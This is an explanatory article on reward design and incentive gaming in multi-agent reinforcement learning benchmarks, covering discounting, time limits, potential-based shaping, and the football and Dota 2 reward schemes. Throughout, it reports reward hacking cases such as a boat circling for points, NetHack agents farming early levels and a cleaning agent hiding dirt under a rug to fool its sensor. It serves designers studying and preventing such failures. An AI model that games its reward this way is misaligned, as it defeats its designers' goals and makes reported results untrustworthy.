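# Reward design and incentive gaming in multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks

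## How rewards and discounting define a multi-agent task

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs act and learn in the same environment, for instance as players in a simulated football match or as a town's traffic lights. Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which are standard environments with agreed scoring rules. The score is a proxy for what the designers care about, such as good football or short journeys, and agents often find ways to raise the score that do little to achieve those goals. To explain how this happens, this section defines a few terms and shows how rewards add up over time.

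### Agents, rewards and Markov games

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step the environment is in some state (in football, the position and speed of the ball and of every player). The agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of that state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called its reward. The task designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces this number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, now usually a neural network that the learning algorithm adjusts. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single match. The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards weighted less.

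A reward function can be very short. For chess, it might give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this reward sparse because it arrives only with the final outcome. In harder games, an untrained agent that moves at random may never reach a rewarded outcome, so designers often add rewards for intermediate steps. The result is called a shaped reward. One form of shaping, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged, but other forms may change them.

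The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function and a discount factor. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this model can include other agents only as parts of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He used the Markov game instead, which has n agents. Each agent i has its own set of actions and its own reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′), where s is the current state, a₁ to aₙ are the agents' actions at that step, and s′ is the next state. The next state also depends on all the agents' actions. Agent i's expected return is therefore a function of every agent's policy, Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), and its best policy cannot be specified without specifying the others' policies. The usual substitute for a best policy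 is an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

The same model covers three kinds of task, depending on how the designer sets the reward functions. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists them as cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive. In a cooperative task, all agents receive one shared reward. In a competitive task, the rewards sum to zero at every step, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. Mixed tasks put no restriction on the rewards, and agents may have reasons both to help and to harm each other. A task in which two teams compete combines cooperation and competition, since teammates share a reward that the other team loses. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, classifies such tasks as mixed.

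Cooperative benchmarks mostly follow a stricter model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a model in which the team receives a single reward R(s, a) for the state and joint action, but each agent sees only its own observations and must choose its actions from its own history of actions and observations. This makes the problem very hard. Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations, and an episode lasts five steps. Each agent can then face 31 different histories, which gives it 2³¹ (about two billion) deterministic policies, and the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. Learning algorithms search a tiny part of that space. The shared reward also gives them little information about which agent contributed, because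 an idle agent receives the same reward as one that did the work.

### The discount factor

Write r₁ for the reward after the agent's next action, r₂ for the one after that, and so on. The discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward 100 steps away counts for γ¹⁰⁰ of its face value. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and this sum serves as a rough measure of how far ahead the agent's objective reaches, its effective horizon. At the values in the table, rewards within the effective horizon carry a little under two thirds of the total weight.

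| γ | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000027 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 100 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1,000 steps |

These three numbers differ in effect much more than they appear to. At γ = 0.9, an immediate reward of 0.0001 outweighs a reward of 1 for a win 100 steps later, while at γ = 0.999 the win keeps nine tenths of its value. The horizon is also measured in steps, and the designer chooses how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, an agent that acts ten times a second has an effective horizon of ten seconds, but one that acts once a second has a horizon of over a minute and a half. In tasks where restraint is rewarded only later, the effective horizon can determine whether cooperating increases an agent's discounted return.

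If episodes can run forever, γ must be below 1 or the return may grow without bound. In tasks of fixed length, γ = 1 works, and people use it mainly to train language models. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes counts as a step, and one reward usually arrives at the end, for example for a correct answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and points out that a lower value would favour short answers. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would be worth about 55 times as much as a correct answer of 5,000.

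### Time limits

The point at which a training episode ends is part of the task. With a limit of T steps, the return is a finite sum that excludes any reward after step T. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state problem. The agent starts in state A, where staying gives no reward. It can jump to state B for a reward of 1, but it can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. Without a time limit, the jump is worth 1 − γ/(1 − γ). This is negative if γ is above one half, in which case the agent should never jump. With the same reward function but a limit of T steps, it should wait until the last step and then jump.

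To learn the second policy, the agent must know how much time remains. Otherwise it cannot distinguish the start of the episode from the end, and the best it can do is stay in A. Pardo and colleagues therefore added the remaining time to the agent's observations in a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, where a hopping robot has to move forward, the agent learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode and fall, a "photo finish" that gained some extra distance. In the same experiments, an agent that could not observe the remaining time, trained with γ = 1, sometimes learned to stay where it was and collect the bonus for not falling over.

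Whether the dive at the finish is good play or a fault depends on why the episode ended. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes the most widely used programming interface for such environments, distinguishes two cases that the interface's predecessor did not clearly separate. An episode terminates when the environment reaches a state, such as success or failure, after which no more reward can be earned. It is truncated when the experimenter stops it even though it could have continued.

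Many learning algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the expected return from that state onwards, and they must treat the two cases differently. No reward follows a true ending, so the last step's learning target is simply its reward r. At a cut-off the target is r + γv(s′), where v(s′) is the algorithm's current estimate of the value of the state the agent had reached. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a set number of laps. If the finish is a true ending, the agent may cross the line in a way that would lead to a crash a moment later, since nothing after the finish affects its return. If the finish is a cut-off, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, even though this makes it slightly slower.

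Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat cut-offs as true endings. When they corrected it, a hopping agent trained only on 200-step episodes kept going for at least a million steps. In multi-agent benchmarks, the distinction is easy to draw in principle. A football match really is over at the final whistle, so a reckless last attack by the losing side is sound play. A traffic simulation that stops after an hour has only run out of computing time, and a controller that lets queues pile up in the last few minutes would score well because the delays after the cut-off are wrongly left out.

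### Goal, reward, objective and score

A benchmark result involves at least four quantities that people often confuse. The designer's goal is what the designer wants, and it may exist only as an intention. The training reward is the number the code returns after each step. The discounted objective is what the algorithm is designed to increase, which is the expected return under a particular γ and time limit. The reported score is whatever measure the researchers put in their results, such as a win rate, an average number of points, or an average speed.

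The reward diverges from the goal most visibly when the goal is hard to reach. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, describes an example from the dungeon game NetHack. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Learning agents win so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train them on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. The proxy is the game's points, which players earn by killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there instead of descending towards the amulet.

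The training objective and the reported score can differ even when both use the same reward function, though this gap gets less attention. Suppose one policy earns 10 points immediately and then nothing, while another earns 20 points after 100 steps. The results table totals undiscounted points, so the second policy scores twice as much. At γ = 0.99, the delayed points are worth only 7.3 in the training objective, so training favors the first policy. At γ = 0.999, they are worth 18.1, and training favors the second. A reader could easily mistake the resulting difference in scores for a difference in skill.

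### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a familiar example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used that score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared, and by doing so it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

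"Did not intend" is a loose phrase, and in 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take an environment, a set Π of policies, and two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected discounted returns of a policy π under each. The two reward functions are hackable relative to Π if there are policies π and π′ in Π such that

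J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ the true reward, the two are hackable when some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable otherwise. They can still be unhackable if the proxy gives equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. The table compares three policies under this true reward and under two proxies, one that rewards cleaning only the attic and one that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

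| Policy | True reward | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its proxy return from 0 to 1, while its true return drops from 2 to 1. The proxy that rewards two rooms also ignores the kitchen, but it never reverses the true order, either among these policies or over all eight combinations of rooms. Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on Π. Without the policy "clean the attic", the attic-only proxy agrees with the true reward on the two remaining policies. A proxy can therefore seem unhackable as long as the learners are too weak to find the policy that makes it hackable.

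Skalse and colleagues show that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The argument is easiest when a policy may choose at random between other policies at the start of an episode. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, and take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. By playing the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, an agent can produce any return in between. Any other policy π therefore has the same return as the mixture with λ = α under R₁ and the mixture with λ = β under R₂. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other, which unhackability forbids. So α and β must be equal for every π, and the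 two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem is strong, but it relies on a strict definition. A single reversal between two policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss, and even if no training run would ever move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe enough under limited optimisation. The result has modest practical use for benchmark designers. Almost any proxy can be hacked by some policy, and designers have to find out by experiment whether agents learn such a policy.

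Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from a flawed environment, and each needs a different fix. With a flawed reward, the agent follows the rules but is rewarded for the wrong thing, so the designer has to change what earns reward. With a flawed environment, the reward may be reasonable, but a bug or missing constraint lets the agent get around the challenge, so the designer has to fix the environment. They add that the boundary between the two is "necessarily fuzzy" because reward and environment together specify the task.

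The line between designing a reward and designing an agent's observations can be fuzzy. A developer named Whidden trained an agent on the game Pokémon Red and, to encourage exploration, rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from earlier ones. The agent stopped in the starting town, in front of animated water and flowers that kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on. He changed the reward, but changing the observations would also have worked, because an agent that observed "flowers" rather than individual pixels would not have got stuck.

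### What other learners change

All of this applies to a single agent, and it carries over to several if the others keep their policies fixed. Agent i then faces an ordinary single-agent environment, and one can ask whether its reward is hackable there in Skalse's sense. Once the others learn too, that environment keeps changing. Dharna and colleagues write that as one agent's strategy evolves, the best strategy for the others changes too. A proxy may therefore work with one set of opponents or partners and fail with the next, even if the reward function stays the same.

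In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and which strategy scores higher depends on the partner's strategy. Suppose each player gets 3 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates, constant defection scores 50 and constant cooperation scores 30. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), constant defection scores only 14, while constant cooperation still scores 30. The ten-round limit also matters, because a player facing tit-for-tat can score 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when the partner can no longer retaliate.

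Learning agents show the same contrast. In the experiments that Dharna and colleagues recount, agents that trained independently on this game kept defecting. A later algorithm, LOLA, had each agent account for how its actions would affect the other's learning. Its agents learned to play tit-for-tat under the same payoffs, which surprised their designers.

Rewards also become harder to use as a measure of progress. In a symmetric two-player game that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that plays against copies of itself has an average reward of zero whether it is a beginner or an expert. To learn whether it has improved, researchers have to test it against a different opponent, and the score then depends partly on which opponent they pick.

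## Football: paying for the ball instead of the goal

Untrained football agents almost never score, so designers often reward them for something that usually comes before a goal, such as reaching the ball. In a much-repeated story, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a player for touching the ball, and the player learned to stay beside it and touch it again and again. The two had entered a machine-learned team in the 1998 simulation league of RoboCup, a robot football competition. People usually trace the story to a 1999 paper on reward shaping by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell.

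The original account, *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999), doesn't mention a player that taps the ball endlessly. It describes a team made by genetic programming, which breeds new programs from the best-scoring old ones. Each team received a fitness score for a whole game, with no reward after each step. The score combined six measures, each weighted to outweigh all the earlier ones together: getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the opponents' half, moving at all, scoring and winning. Kicking could change a player's score by at most a hundredth of a point, while a goal was worth a whole point. In a longer draft, Andre and Teller add that kicks earned credit only if the ball rolled out of kicking range, which would exclude gentle tapping, but they don't explain why they added this condition. Perhaps an earlier version of the team did tap the ball endlessly, but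 neither text mentions it, so the story is best treated as unconfirmed.

### Why touching can beat scoring

The arithmetic behind the story is sound. Suppose a player earns 0.1 at every step in which it touches the ball, and 1 for a goal, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, touching the ball at every step forever is worth

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

A goal is worth at most 1, even if the player can score immediately, while eleven touches in a row are worth slightly more than 1.

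The result depends on the discount factor, the reward per touch, and what happens after a goal. At γ = 0.9, endless touching is worth only 1, the same as an immediate goal. If play restarts after a goal, the player can score and then return to touching, but at γ = 0.99 this is better than endless touching only if the player gets back to the ball within ten steps. With a smaller reward per touch, below 0.01 at γ = 0.99, an immediate goal is better than endless touching. The reward must be smaller still if the player has to give up touches on its way to the goal.

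The same fault appeared in Ubisoft's Roller Champions, a game in which players on skates carry a ball past a series of checkpoints and then try to score. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes an attempt to get the ball carrier to skate on the walls by giving it a reward of up to 0.003 per step, depending on its height. The reward for scoring a point was 2. The agents collected the wall reward and stopped playing the game. At γ = 0.999, a steady 0.003 per step would be worth 3, so even a reward this small can outweigh scoring.

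### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed paying for changes in the agent's situation. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. On moving from s to s′, the agent receives the usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be 1 when the player is beside the ball and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. Arriving at the ball then pays 0.99, every further step beside it costs 0.01, and leaving it costs 1. If the player goes from s to s′ and back, the two payments, with the second discounted by one step, add up to

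[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(s) − Φ(s′)] = (γ² − 1)Φ(s).

This is never positive when Φ(s) is zero or more, so the player cannot gain reward by leaving the ball and coming back. Staying forever gains it nothing either, because the discounted 0.01 penalties add up to cancel the 0.99 it received on arrival.

The same cancellation proves the general result. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted payments are

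[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so shaping changes the agent's return by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. This also holds when potentials are negative, although a single loop can then yield a net gain in shaping reward, because later shaping rewards cancel that gain.

The ranking of policies, including which are best, therefore stays the same. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the shaped reward is unhackable relative to the original.

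*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the theorem's conditions. The added reward must have exactly the form above, with the learner's own discount factor. If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state, and that state's potential must be 0. The final potential should also be 0 in any other episode with a true ending. Otherwise, an episode that ends after T steps leaves an uncancelled γᵀΦ(s_T), and the player is rewarded for standing beside the ball at the final whistle. At an artificial cut-off, the potential should stay as it is, because the algorithm's estimate of the value of later play already allows for it.

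Klassen illustrates the difference with a simulated bicycle. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step subtracts 1 from the reward, and a step in the right direction also adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one back give a total reward of 1, and the bicycle can repeat them forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, the step back also loses 3, and the total for the two steps is −2.

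The guarantee covers only the added shaping rewards and does not fix a faulty original reward. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent to clean a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells. The reward came from a sensor that could not distinguish a clean cell from one where a rug covered the dirt. Potential-based shaping rewards guided the agent towards dirt and, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. The trained agent reached a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24 but delivered no dirt. A second agent, with penalties for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, delivered two of the four units. Osei also gave that agent demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the penalties alone, and both agents trained on a single layout. The first result still shows that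 correct shaping can help an agent learn the wrong task.

The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which would make the remaining problem easy. In football, this would be something like the expected discounted goals from each position under perfect play, which a designer does not know. Distance to the goal is a crude substitute, and a poorly chosen potential can slow learning.

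### Several learners and several equilibria

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the theorem to several learners by applying the cancellation to one agent at a time. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of each of agent i's policies by the same amount. A best response to the other agents' policies therefore remains one, and a set of policies from which no agent could gain by switching alone remains an equilibrium. This holds no matter how many agents receive shaping rewards.

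The proof does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a two-player game. The first player chooses whether the pair stays out, for a reward of 9, or enters a second round, where each player chooses a or b. They get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. Entering and matching is an equilibrium, whether on a or on b. Devlin and Kudenko also count staying out as an equilibrium, though strictly this requires the first player to be unsure what the second will choose. If the first player could match that choice more than 95 percent of the time, the expected reward for entering would exceed 9. Entering and mismatching is never an equilibrium, because the first player could stay out instead.

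The players used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Without shaping, the players ended up entering and matching 72 percent of the time. With potentials that favoured matching, this rose to 100 percent. Devlin and Kudenko then tried a deliberately misleading potential of 5 at the start, 10 in the second round, 15 after a mismatch and 0 elsewhere. Matching fell to 0 percent, and the players settled on staying out.

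They never settled on mismatching, even though it had the highest potential. The table shows why, taking γ = 1 as in the experiment and a potential of 0 once the episode is over. Its last column shows a different scheme from the same study, which paid flat bonuses of 10 for entering and 30 for mismatching. (It also paid 5 at the start, omitted here because every path includes it.)

| What the players do | Game reward | Payments from the misleading potential | Game reward plus flat bonuses |
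|---|---|---|---|
| Enter and match | 10 | 5 − 10 + 0 = −5 | 20 |
| Enter and mismatch | −10 | 5 + 5 − 15 = −5 | 30 |
| Stay out | 9 | −5 + 0 + 0 = −5 | 9 |

The misleading potential subtracts 5 from the total reward of every path, so their ranking doesn't change. The flat bonuses give mismatching the highest total reward, and the players who received them learned to mismatch.

The misleading potential did harm because it adds 5 for a mismatch immediately and subtracts 15 one step later, which at first gave the players reason to mismatch. Each mismatch also lost them 10 in the game itself, so entering looked worse than taking a safe 9. Once the first player stopped entering, the pair had little chance to practise matching. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* had shown that, for a single learner, this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing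 the starting values in the Q-table. A single learner in a stable environment can correct bad starting values with enough exploration, but when two agents learn together, each agent's early choices affect what the other learns, and the effect can be permanent.

The players settled on a strategy sooner with the misleading potential, even though the result was worse. They settled on staying out after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped players took 29,000 to settle. On a benchmark chart, the players with the misleading potential would have looked like the more efficient learners.

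*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training. The shaping reward must use each state's potential from when the agent visited it, so that the terms cancel as before. Devlin and Kudenko tested this by drawing a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every visit, although the largest reward in the game was only 10. In this version, staying out gave a reward of 5 and the learning settings were different. Players without shaping learned to match less than 10 percent of the time. Players with random potentials matched more often and never settled on mismatching. The potentials contained no useful advice about the game, so the improvement must have come from changes in the players' exploration.

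Two research groups comparing learning algorithms can use the same football simulator and the same reward for goals, add different potential-based shaping rewards, and get teams that play at different equilibria. Both teams may be playing sound strategies for the original game, and part of the gap in their scores may come from the shaping rewards rather than the algorithms. In *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, Devlin, Kudenko and Marek Grześ studied KeepAway, a football exercise in which one group tries to keep the ball from another. They used potentials to encourage players to keep a minimum distance from teammates and to take on particular roles. These choices affect how a team coordinates, so a fair comparison of algorithms should report them.

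### Checkpoints and fading rewards

Designers often limit shaping rewards in simpler ways. Google Research Football, a simulator of eleven-a-side football, gives a reward of 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one, with optional checkpoint rewards. The checkpoints divide the opponents' half into ten regions by distance from the goal, and a team receives 0.1 the first time in an episode that it has the ball in each region. A team that scores also receives any checkpoint rewards it has not yet collected, so it doesn't lose them by shooting from a distance.

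Carrying the ball back and forth between two regions earns nothing after the first visit, which rules out the endless loop. Checkpoint rewards can still reverse the order of two teams. Suppose the episode ends at the first goal. One team takes the ball through all ten regions every time and never scores, for an average undiscounted return of 1. Another plays long balls, scores in 40 percent of episodes and collects nothing in the rest, so its average return is only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, even though it is better at scoring. But checkpoints add between 0 and 1 to the undiscounted return, so they cannot reverse the order of two teams whose average goal differences are more than one goal per episode apart.

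A smaller football project, *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021), gives an agent a large reward the first time the ball comes within kicking distance. The agent cannot earn this reward again by leaving the ball and coming back. After the first reward, it receives rewards for moving the ball closer to the opponents' goal and penalties for moving it towards its own goal or for going far from the ball.

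Another option is to reward basic skills early in training and then phase those rewards out. In 2017, OpenAI trained simulated robots against each other in several games, including sumo wrestling and a contest between a penalty taker and a goalkeeper. The robots initially received dense (frequent) rewards for basics such as standing and moving forward. In sumo, the early reward included a penalty for distance from the centre of the ring. OpenAI gradually reduced these early rewards to zero, after which only winning and losing counted. The robots learned to tackle, duck and feint, though none of these moves was rewarded directly.

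Once the shaping rewards reach zero, the training reward depends only on the result of the match, so the final objective no longer favours posing in the middle of the ring. Before then, the incentives can still be wrong. If the touch reward starts at 0.1 and falls steadily to zero, with γ = 0.99, endless touching remains better than an immediate goal until the touch reward drops below 0.01, 90 percent of the way through the reduction. If the player has never scored by then, the touch reward disappears before the player has found another source of reward. The early phase can also steer agents towards one equilibrium rather than another, and fading out the shaping rewards does not undo that.

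Fading out the shaping reward does not affect how much a team depends on its training opponents. OpenAI found that its robots learned policies tailored to one opponent and failed against new ones. It fixed this by training each robot against several opponents, including earlier versions. This changes the environment, and it would have been necessary even with only a win-or-lose reward.

### Small weights and separate skills

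Some designers keep the extra rewards throughout training but make them small. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a goal a weight of 1,000 and speed towards the ball a weight of 0.05. Ignoring discounting, a robot moving towards the ball at one metre per second would need 20,000 steps to earn as much as it would for one goal. Andre and Teller's solution is similar, but it fixes the order of importance by design. A weighted sum preserves that order only if the small rewards cannot accumulate for too long. A constant reward of 0.05 per step for speed is worth 5 in total at γ = 0.99, but would be worth 5,000, or five goals, at γ = 0.99999.

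Rewards for speed also appear in team play. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) rewards a player's speed towards the ball and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Other useful behaviour can emerge without its own reward. The agents in *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had to look around to find the ball, and they learned to do so without a reward term for searching. Adding such a term risks creating a new reward loop and may bring little benefit.

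More recent work still uses detailed hand-written rewards, but it separates them by skill. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026), a humanoid robot learns to move, dribble, kick and trap the ball. At each step, it receives a shared reward plus the terms for whichever skill is active. A kick should speed the ball up and a trap should slow it down, so rewarding both at once would give the policy conflicting incentives. Conditions such as possession of the ball or the phase of contact also turn individual terms on and off.

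Separating the terms removes conflicts between skills, but a robot can still exploit a term while the corresponding skill is active. For example, one kicking term rewards correct alignment with the ball, and a robot that could collect this reward indefinitely would have a reason to line up and never shoot. The conditions on possession and contact can prevent this if they stop the reward at the right moment. A learner that chose its own active skill could also stay in whichever one gave the most reward.

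## Dota 2: individual reward, team reward and the discount factor

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, learned from a reward with about twenty entries. Its designers also had to decide how much the five teammates should share that reward and how far into the future they should consider rewards.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience, largely from killing weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero every 0.133 seconds, or roughly 20,000 times a game. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network learned by self-play, playing against its latest version in 80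 percent of games and older versions in the rest.

### What the reward pays for

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give their goal as the highest possible probability of beating professional players. A reward for winning alone would arrive only after thousands of actions, so members of the team who knew the game wrote a list of things that players generally consider good. They wrote it once, at the start of the project, and made only minor changes afterwards. These are the main entries:

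| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking all the health of the enemy ancient | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | The hero concerned |
| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | The hero concerned |
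| Gaining or losing health, as a share of the maximum | 2 | The hero concerned |
| Landing the last hit on a creep | −0.16 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |

The penalty for killing an enemy offsets part of the reward for the gold and experience the kill brings, which are rewarded separately. If a kill brings 200 gold and 300 experience, the hero's total reward is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.2. The designers thought kills would be rewarded too heavily without the penalty. They corrected the reward for last hits in the same way.

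The health entry is designed to penalize the same loss of health more heavily when a hero has less health left. A hero that drops from full health to 90 percent loses about 0.10 in reward, while one that drops from 10 percent to zero loses about 0.44, on top of the penalty for dying.

Berner and colleagues based the reward list loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantee does not apply. One reason is that a hero earns reward for gaining gold but keeps that reward when it loses the gold, so the rewards do not cancel as changes in a potential would. A team could therefore, in principle, earn more shaped reward while winning less often.

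### Subtracting and scaling

If both teams avoid each other and collect gold, the reward table alone gives all ten heroes reward for as long as the game lasts, and neither team has much reason to end it. OpenAI Five's designers therefore subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. If the heroes on both teams average 0.6 a minute before the subtraction, each team averages zero after it. The ten rewards always add up to zero, so a longer game cannot benefit both teams.

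The subtraction also means that every reward for attacking rewards the other team for defending, because a team that loses a tower now loses as much as the other side gains. It adds a little reward sharing within each team too. When a hero dies, its penalty of −1 lowers its team's average by 0.2, so each of the five opponents gains 0.2, even those far away.

The second correction concerns time. Heroes late in the game can kill many creeps with one stroke, so most of the reward in a game comes from its last part, and a learner would neglect the opening. Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

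0.6^(T/10),

where T is the number of minutes since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and about 0.13 after forty. This also changes how the rewards compare with a win. At the start, 833 units of gold are worth as much to the hero that collects them as the 5 points for winning. At forty minutes, it would take about 6,400.

### Team spirit

The third correction, which OpenAI called team spirit, sets how much of the reward teammates share. If ρᵢ is hero i's own reward and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, hero i receives

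rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where τ (tau) is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose hero 5 distracts the enemy and dies, for −1, while hero 1 uses the opening to collect gold and experience worth 3. The other three earn nothing, and the average is 0.4.

| Hero | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Team total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

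The team gains 2 from the sacrifice whatever τ is. Hero 5 receives −1 + 1.4τ, so it does better by staying safe unless τ is above about 0.71. Low values of τ also give teammates a reason to compete for gold. If either of two heroes could land the last hit on a creep, the one that does earns more than the other at any τ below 1, even when the gold would be more useful to its teammate.

Full sharing removes that conflict but makes learning slower. Suppose each hero's own reward varies randomly by the same amount, independently of the others. At τ = 1, the effect of one hero's action on its reward shrinks by a factor of 5, but the random variation shrinks only by a factor of √5. The learner then needs about five times as many games to measure the effect as precisely.

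OpenAI started the main training run at τ = 0.3 and raised it to 1. In smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues tried several fixed values and rated the agents with TrueSkill, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 percent of games. Agents with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, but those with τ = 0.5 were ahead by 150 to 175. The final system reached about 250, and Berner and colleagues only hypothesise that full sharing (τ = 1) is best at that level.

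A later result suggests that full sharing was unnecessary. OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the code and raised τ only to 0.8. Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of τ, because the original run also went through months of changes to the game and the network.

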